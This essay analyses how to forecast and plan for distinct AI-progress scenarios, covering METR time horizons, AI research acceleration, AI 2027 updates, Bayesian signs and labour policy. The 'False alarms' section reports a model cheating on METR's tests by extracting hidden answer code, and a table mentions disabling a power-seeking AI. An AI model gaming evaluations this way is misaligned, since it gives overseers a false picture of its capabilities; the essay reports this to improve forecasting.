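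This study is strong evidence about ordinary text-based tasks, but weaker evidence about Murray's ten-step jobs. The prompts contained all the necessary information, and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. That excludes long projects in which an AI system has to use other software and an early mistake can ruin the later work. A reliability threshold is most likely in those projects. The data also stop in 2025, and AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 look more like a crashing wave.

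Broader measures of capability show progress accelerating, but no clear jump. METR (2026) describes a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, although the pace depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Although acceleration is not a jump, it helps Murray's case because it shortens the transition.

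Adoption has been smoother still. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of US businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18%, but only because the Census Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. That is growth of about 50% a year, slightly slower than the roughly 60% a year before the change.

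Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the same survey by firm size and finds a steady rise in every group, up to 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026. Its data measure payment instead of recent use, and the size of the gap suggests that they also cover different businesses. They show a jump just after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but a steady rise since then.

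A steady national trend is compatible with Murray's claim that firms adopt AI suddenly. If each firm switches in a single week but those weeks are spread over ten years, total adoption will rise smoothly. For growth to jump, many firms would have to switch at about the same time and change how they work, not just buy a subscription. So far, few seem to have changed much. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The smooth trend is therefore mostly evidence about early, shallow use, and a jump could still come later.

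The best theoretical reason to expect distinct worlds is that AI can speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. A shortage of computing power or data could slow this loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, because efficiency can't make up for missing ability, just as no number of first-year students could replace a leading researcher. A threshold like this could create two distinct futures, because a small difference in the strength of the feedback near the threshold would determine whether progress runs away.

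Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the most extreme version, in which capabilities grow without limit by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent models suggest. It requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink toward zero. For example, if the first trip takes six months and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into a year, but if every trip takes six months, only two do, however large the improvements are. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would fall between ordinary progress and an explosion. Even an explosion in capabilities would have to pass through factories, regulators and firms before it appeared in GDP.

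### When the split pays

A forecaster can run the test with rough numbers before doing the full work. The inputs are the probability of each world, the mean forecast in each, and a typical standard deviation within them. If two worlds are equally likely, knowing which one we are in removes at least half of the variance when the gap between the means is at least twice that standard deviation. If one world has a 14% chance, the gap must be about 2.9 times the standard deviation, and if it has a 5% chance, about 4.6 times. In the economists' forecasts, growth is 1 point higher in the rapid world than otherwise, but it would have to be about 4.4 points higher to reach this threshold.

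Variance is the wrong test if a decision depends on an unlikely outcome. Suppose a government cares only about whether growth will exceed 5%. If growth in each world follows a bell curve with the economists' combined mean and spread for that world, the chance is about 3% under slow or moderate progress and 21% under rapid progress. That is seven times as high, even though which world we are in explains only 5% of the variance.

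Splitting the forecast by world is worthwhile if the gap between worlds is at least two or three times the spread within them, or if the probability of an outcome that would alter a decision differs greatly between worlds. Organisers can test this on about ten forecasters before writing a long survey, and should check each person's answers as well as the group's. If neither condition holds for anyone, a single unconditional forecast with a good range will be almost as informative and take much less work.

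## Watching for signs of which world is arriving

A world forecast needs revising as evidence comes in. Murray proposes following a few early signs, which he calls Key World Indicators. A good indicator is much more likely in one world than in the others, appears early enough to be useful, and is easy to measure.

Bayes' rule determines how far a sign should change the forecast. We multiply the probability of each world by the chance of seeing the sign in that world, then divide each result by the sum of the results.

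| | Rapid | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the sign | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of the sign in that world | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Product | 16% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Probability after the sign | 49% | 46% | 5% |

The products add up to 32.5%, which is the overall chance of seeing the sign. The probability of rapid progress more than doubles but stays just below half, because moderate progress was much more likely to begin with. Only the ratios between the chances of seeing the sign in each world matter, so chances of 8%, 3% and 0.5% would lead to the same forecast.

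If the sign doesn't appear by its deadline, the same calculation gives 6% for rapid progress, 52% for moderate and 42% for slow. Forecasters should write down the deadline and the chances in advance, because afterwards they can easily decide that a missing sign never mattered.

Related signs are easy to overcount. Suppose a second sign has the same chances of 80%, 30% and 5%. If the two signs were independent within each world, seeing both would raise the probability of rapid progress to 74%. But if they are high scores on two similar programming tests, a model that scores well on one will usually score well on the other in any world. Once the first sign has appeared, the chances of the second might be 95%, 80% and 60%. The probability of rapid progress would then be 54%, so the second test should add 5 points rather than 25.

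### Murray's candidates

Murray argues against using ordinary benchmarks as indicators. A benchmark has a maximum score, and once the best models approach it, their scores look the same in every world. Developers also train models for well-known tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. He instead suggests outcome measures such as METR's time horizon, capability thresholds, the full automation of AI research, and the behaviour of forecasts.

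A capability threshold turns a measurement into a yes-or-no sign, which can mislead when the measurement is close to the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Factors of 1.97 and 2.03 are almost identical as evidence about which world we are in, so forecasters should update on the number itself,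 not on whether it crosses the threshold.

Full automation of AI research would be a very strong sign, because it is almost impossible in a slow world. But it would come only after much of the rapid scenario had already happened, and it would be hard to observe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI, and no company is likely to test that choice. The share of research that AI already does is an earlier sign and is easier to track.

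Large swings in forecasts show that news is arriving, but they add little to the forecasts. If a forecaster raises the probability of the rapid world from 20% to 49%, the 49% already reflects whatever caused the change, so treating the swing as further evidence would count the same news twice.

A steady drift in forecasts is more informative, because good forecasters should not repeatedly be wrong in the same direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too low to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a forecaster keeps revising upwards, readers have reason to expect a higher number than the latest revision.

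Acceleration is harder to interpret. A series of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours accelerates if we count hours but is steady if we count doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show whether AI progress is accelerating, because nobody can show that one more unit always means the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in time horizons could therefore speed up or slow down while the underlying ability improved at a constant rate.

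### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is METR's name for the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its success to the human time. For a task that takes a person t hours, we can write the curve as:

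P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h. The parameter b measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.8, for example, the 80% horizon is a little under a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

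METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In the partition based on METR's figures, the rapid world requires a horizon of 1,000 hours by the end of 2028. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 5,000 hours by then. The rapid world would arrive if the doubling time were below about five and a half months, and the slow world only if it were longer than about 19 months.

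However, an increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in November implies a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would only just pass 1,000 hours. The comparison is rough because the February figure comes from an older set of tasks, but it shows the moderate world is still a serious possibility.

Horizon estimates are very uncertain for long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for February's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its tasks at the time. Excluding public tasks lowers the same model's estimated horizon by 40%, according to an analysis of METR's modelling choices (METR, 2026). The November update includes longer tasks, which should help, although human completion times for such tasks are harder to obtain.

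The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Large systematic errors in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even if the true horizon were 17 hours instead of 40, doubling every 3.6 months would take it past 2,000 hours by the end of 2028. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. In January 2026, a new task set reduced METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

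The November update also covered work that requires judgement, where progress looks much slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results favour the slow or moderate world over the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive work.

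### AI's share of AI research

AI companies now publish measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), the company says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That ratio would be a reliable sign of progress if the agents' work were as valuable as the researchers', but agents may do many tasks that researchers would otherwise have skipped.

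Success rates on real tasks are easier to interpret. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

These figures suggest a 50% horizon of about three hours on real work, compared with a week on METR's tasks. The gap is even wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. This was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

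Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible as stated, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a highly capable agent would have a very short 80% horizon. Anthropic may also be ahead of the other two companies. Still, impossible tasks cannot explain why OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts, unless people began giving agents more impossible tasks.

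The strongest evidence for the rapid world comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. It also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times from other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

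In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. But the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so Murray's objection to benchmarks applies here. Epoch AI noted the same limitation in its own evidence of acceleration, which came mostly from programming and mathematics. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

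### What the readings add up to

To combine the readings, we need to estimate how likely each one is in each world. The estimates below are rough, and each is conditional on the readings above it having already appeared.

| Reading in autumn 2026 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon is about a week and doubles every few months | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before | 30% | 45% | 65% |
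| AI can't yet design useful tests of AI | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| OpenAI's agents complete about half of two-to-four-hour tasks | 30% | 50% | 40% |

If we start from the economists' average probabilities, these readings lower the probability of slow progress from 39% to 7%, and raise that of moderate progress from 47% to 66% and that of rapid progress from 14% to 27%. They are much stronger evidence against slow progress than for rapid progress. The survey's scenarios include robotics, but none of the readings covers robots, so they could overstate the change.

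The second row depends heavily on the first, because both measure well-defined technical tasks. If we ignored this dependence and used chances of 10%, 25% and 60% for Anthropic's acceleration, the probability of rapid progress would rise to 39% instead of 27%.

### Choosing signs with question clusters

Two existing methods for choosing signs are more systematic than intuition. In an October 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting by connecting each scenario to a cluster of short-term questions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their view that scenarios often give too panoramic a picture of the future, while forecasting gives a picture that is too narrow.

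Each question needs a clear answer. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) illustrates this with the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future would know how to answer it. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. *Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a simplified version for the center's forecasting platform, Foretell, which chose several metrics to represent each broad scenario.

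A cluster of questions for the rapid world might include whether AI will design a test that METR's staff find useful by the end of 2027, whether the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks will exceed a day, and whether a home robot will pass an independent trial. One positive answer would be weak evidence, but three from such different areas would be hard to explain in a slow world. The method doesn't determine which questions deserve the most attention, and several questions in a cluster can still track the same sign.

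### Ranking signs with conditional trees

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful different questions would be. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate.

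The events form a tree in which each step assumes the previous ones, which avoids overcounting. In an invented example, learning that a person is vaccinated halves their estimated risk of catching a disease. Learning that they were also exposed to it multiplies that halved estimate by 3.5, which makes it 1.75 times the original. We can multiply the two factors because the 3.5 already assumes the person is vaccinated.

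The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from it. They also expressed this value as a share of the uncertainty that a perfect answer would remove.

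We can calculate a similar share for the sign at the start of this section using variance. Before we check for the sign, the variance for rapid progress is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After we check, it averages about 0.12 across the two possible results, so the sign removes about 26% of the uncertainty. A more dramatic sign can remove much less. If it had a 1% chance of appearing in the rapid world and a 0.01% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the probability of rapid progress to 96%, but it would remove less than 1% of the uncertainty on average because it would almost never appear.

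McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The table shows the five best in each group.

| Question from the interviews | Uncertainty removed | Popular question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or access to their money | 3.55% | AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet | 0.27% |
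| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every popular one. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. For questions with answers due from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

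The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions because they find them interesting, not as signs of extinction. Eight forecasters is also a very small group, and some of the study's forecasts took no more than a minute. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and the researchers can't check whether they do until the first answers come in 2030.

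The method would work well for judging which AI world we are in, but most of these questions would not. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, which could occur in any of the three worlds. Revenue from deep learning is the exception, because it reflects both how capable AI is and how much people use it.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts changed

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its authors have repeatedly compared the scenario with events and published changes to their forecasts, a rare public example of updating.

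*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, events that the scenario places in 2027 would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. Averaging the predictions within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their main estimate to about 75%, which would put the same events between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

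Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier over the same period. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included new measurements from METR and a shorter estimate of the doubling time.

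By August, the group was less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives software engineers as further signs. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

Lifland and colleagues then changed their forecasts substantially because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In November they estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had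 been the earliest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The group used several methods to reach the new date. One was to run its model many times and keep only the runs that matched METR's estimate, a way to apply Bayes' rule by simulation. This gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of its acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the methods were independent.

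Such a surprising measurement might also be wrong. Suppose an effect of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR had an 80% chance of finding one that large if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise the probability that the effect is real to only 25%. The authors may have had good reasons to trust METR more and their model less, since they were already looking for weaknesses in the model. But if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would be much less remarkable.

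Publishing the forecasts made this criticism possible, because anyone can see what the authors expected, which evidence changed their minds and by how much. Two comparisons with the same scenario can also disagree, since measurable progress was slower than in *AI 2027* while AI's contribution to research was ahead of it.

### False alarms

A model that cheats on tests can produce a false alarm. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In the partition based on METR's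 figures, 11 hours is well within the slow range and 270 is within the moderate one, so forecasters need to agree in advance how to treat cheating.

False alarms are also more likely when forecasters watch many signs. If each of 20 independent signs has a 5% chance of appearing in the slow world, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A commentator who reports only the sign that appeared will make rapid progress look likely. But if the signs have the chances from the first example, seeing exactly one of the 20 is about 55 times as likely in the slow world as in the moderate one, because the 19 missing signs together outweigh the one that appeared.

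### Capability without adoption

Most of the signs above concern what AI can do, and leave open how soon firms will use it.

Revenue provides some evidence of adoption. Kokotajlo notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. But revenue can come from a small number of heavy users, and programmers may not be typical workers. The Census Bureau's figure, that about a quarter of businesses use AI, covers the whole economy but includes firms that use it only occasionally.

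Growth and productivity statistics are closer to what policymakers care about, but they are weak signs if the economists are right. Suppose growth averages 2.0% a year in the slow world and 3.3% in the rapid one, and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A year of 3.3% growth is only 1.24 times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one. On average, about 11 years of data would be needed to make one world ten times as likely as the other. If growth in the rapid world were 15%, as in Murray's example, one year of data would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

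The share of working hours in which people use generative AI would be a better early sign of adoption. The median economist expects this share to be about three times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one by 2030, and surveys could detect such a difference years before growth figures became clear. The surveys would also need to track work that AI does without people, which this share leaves out.

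## Planning with several worlds in view

A government deciding how to help workers whom AI might displace can use both levels of a forecast. The object forecasts help it estimate how much good a policy would do in each world, and the world forecast supplies the weights:

value of a policy = Σ P(world) × value of the policy in that world

A plan's value in each world should be averaged over the whole range of outcomes there. Suppose a retraining programme has 2 million places, and AI is equally likely to displace 1 million or 3 million workers in a given world. The programme would retrain 1 million people in the first case and 2 million in the second, an average of 1.5 million. An estimate based only on the central forecast of 2 million displaced workers would be 2 million people retrained, which is too high.

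### Retraining, income support or both

The table shows invented payoffs for three plans, measured as net benefit in billions of dollars compared with doing nothing in the same world.

| Plan | Progress is not rapid | Progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Worker retraining | 40 | 10 |
| Broad income support | −20 | 100 |
| Mixed plan | 30 | 50 |

Retraining helps most when there are other jobs to train for. Broad income support costs more than it is worth if most people keep their jobs, but is very valuable if many lose them.

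The economists' average probability of rapid progress is 14%. At that probability, retraining is worth 0.86 × 40 + 0.14 × 10 = 35.8, the mixed plan 32.8 and income support −3.2, so retraining is best. At 27%, the rough estimate from the autumn 2026 readings, the mixed plan is best, at 35.4 compared with 31.9 for retraining.

If p is the probability of rapid progress, retraining is worth 40 − 30p and the mixed plan is worth 30 + 20p. These are equal when p is 20%. The same calculation shows that income support overtakes the mixed plan at 50%. To choose among the plans, a government therefore only needs to know whether the probability is below 20%, between 20% and 50%, or above 50%.

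The thresholds depend on the payoffs. Compared with retraining, the mixed plan loses 10 if progress is not rapid and gains 40 if it is, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If the gain were 90, the threshold would be 10%, and the economists' 14% would justify the mixed plan. Two officials who agree about AI can still choose different plans if they disagree about what the plans would achieve.

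The mixed plan is better than an equal split between the two pure plans would be if benefits halved with the budget. That split would be worth 10 without rapid progress and 55 with it, and it could never beat both pure plans. A mixture is worthwhile only if the first part of each budget does the most good, for example because it pays for the most useful courses and reaches the people in greatest need.

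### Plans for every world, for one world and for buying time

Some measures are useful in every world. Modern computer systems for unemployment benefits would help in an ordinary recession as well as after mass automation, so a government can justify them without forecasting which world it is in. The broad income support in the example suits only the rapid world.

A planner who distrusts the probabilities can look for a plan that is not very bad in any world. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, from the research organisation RAND, argues that relying on predictions can hinder good decisions when surprises are certain, and recommends robust solutions and learning instead. One measure of robustness is a plan's largest possible regret, where regret is how far the plan falls short of the best plan for the world that arrives. The largest regret is 90 for retraining,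 60 for income support and 50 for the mixed plan, so the mixed plan is the most robust by this measure. But a planner who minimises the largest regret would choose the mixed plan even if rapid progress had only a 1% chance, when retraining would have an expected value of 39.7 and the mixed plan 30.2.

Other measures let a government wait for more evidence before committing. It could start with retraining and build a payment system that it would use only if a sign of rapid progress appeared. To value this option, we can start by calculating the most that information could be worth, using a standard formula from Doss-Gollin (2026), *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, a government that knew in advance which world it would be in would gain 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 on average. Without that knowledge, its best plan is worth 34, so perfect information is worth 18.

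A real sign is imperfect, so it is worth less. Suppose it has an 80% chance of appearing if progress is rapid and a 20% chance otherwise. If it appears, the probability of rapid progress rises to 50% and the government switches to the mixed plan. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 6% and the government continues retraining. This strategy is worth 38.8, or 4.8 more than choosing now.

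If the payment system costs 2, the strategy is still worthwhile as long as starting late reduces the mixed plan's benefit in the rapid world by less than 17.5. That margin is generous for payments the government can start within months, but not for a fund that needs decades to grow.

### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how severe the economic change is. The company did not necessarily endorse them, and most came from outside economists and policy experts.

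| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for on-the-job training; tax breaks for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power supply |
| Moderate: wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce | Help for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing or AI output |
| Fast-moving: potentially dramatic job losses and rising inequality | Public investment funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low-rate tax on business wealth |

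These scenarios describe economic effects instead of AI capabilities. That would be a poor basis for forecasting employment, but it is reasonable for choosing policies, because a worker who has lost a job needs help however capable the AI is. The list gives no probabilities, so a government cannot tell from it how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of the ideas, since faster permits would help it build data centres and taxes on computing would reduce its profits.

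In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller framework that uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger. Its three tiers start at about 5% unemployment, about 10%, and above historical peaks. The lowest tier includes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. The middle tier includes longer unemployment benefits, and universal basic income is a candidate for the highest. Each tier is meant to give people time to adapt and governments time to judge whether they need the next.

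The trigger may fail in the world the economists expect. Their median forecast for unemployment under rapid progress is only 6%, even though they expect participation to fall to 55% by 2050. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so millions could leave the workforce without setting off the 10% tier. Anthropic recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

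Some measures need to start before any trigger is met. The framework proposes investment accounts for every American and places them in the lowest tier because they need time to grow. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 after twenty years but only $1,280 after five. Anthropic also expects to phase out some of the early tools in the highest tier, because policies that tie income more closely to having a job could make matters worse if demand for human labour falls permanently.

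### Six policies with and without the rapid world

Karger and colleagues included policy questions partly because of Anthropic's 2025 proposals. Respondents forecast growth and participation with none of six policies in place, and with exactly one of them in place by the end of 2026. They made these forecasts both unconditionally and for the rapid world. The table gives the economists' median estimates of each policy's effect by 2030, in percentage points, and the shares of economists and of the public who supported it.

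| Policy | Growth | Growth, rapid | Participation | Participation, rapid | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year per displaced worker | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
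| "Manhattan Project for AI", costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed jobs at $15 an hour or more | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Retraining and guaranteed jobs would each raise participation twice as much in the rapid world as in the unconditional forecast. This disagrees with the worked example, in which retraining is less useful under rapid progress. Some economists shared the example's assumption and wrote that AI might automate work faster than people could retrain.

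The growth estimates are too rough to rank the policies closely. The median economist forecast growth of 3.0% in the rapid world with none of the policies in place, but the main forecast for that world was 3.3%. That gap of 0.3 percentage points is as large as the biggest effect in the table. The policies can't explain it, because the median economist gave none of them more than a 15% chance of adoption by the end of 2026.

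Growth and participation also leave out much of what people want from a policy. Most economists supported more generous unemployment benefits despite expecting no effect on either, and some valued the benefits for protecting household spending after a job loss. Guaranteed jobs had the largest effect on participation and the least support, partly because economists doubted that the work would be productive. A planner who wants to reduce hardship therefore needs object forecasts of hardship.

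The survey asked respondents whether they supported each policy without specifying a world. An economist who accepts the payoffs in the worked example and gives rapid progress a 14% chance would oppose broad income support today but choose it if rapid progress were certain. The survey would record only the opposition. It also can't show who would support a policy later, after a sign of rapid progress, because its forecasts assume adoption by the end of 2026. Asking respondents whether they would support each policy in each world would have shown whether economists and the public disagree about values or about which world to plan for.

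### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes a different case for planning under uncertainty. He considers when AI will become transformative, meaning roughly that it could take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He argues that nobody should hold either "short" or "long" timelines, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them are very uncertain themselves.

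One of Ord's examples is a forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of this happening by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, and thinks governments do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take longer to produce results. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. Even if the book were worthless in that case, it would keep 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field or training students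 can also have large benefits if there is time.

Plans for later arrival should also assume a less familiar world. Ord writes that by 2035 different companies might lead AI, export controls might have helped China build its own chip industry, and unemployment might have reached double digits. A policy designed around today's companies and politicians could be useless by then.

Ord and Murray both reject single numbers, but they divide the uncertainty differently. Murray separates a few kinds of world and gives little probability to anything between them. Ord spreads probability over a continuous range of dates, with plenty in the middle. But he sometimes groups the dates, as when he divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. He warns against planning only for the most likely term. A planner could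 use this partition to make object forecasts within each term.

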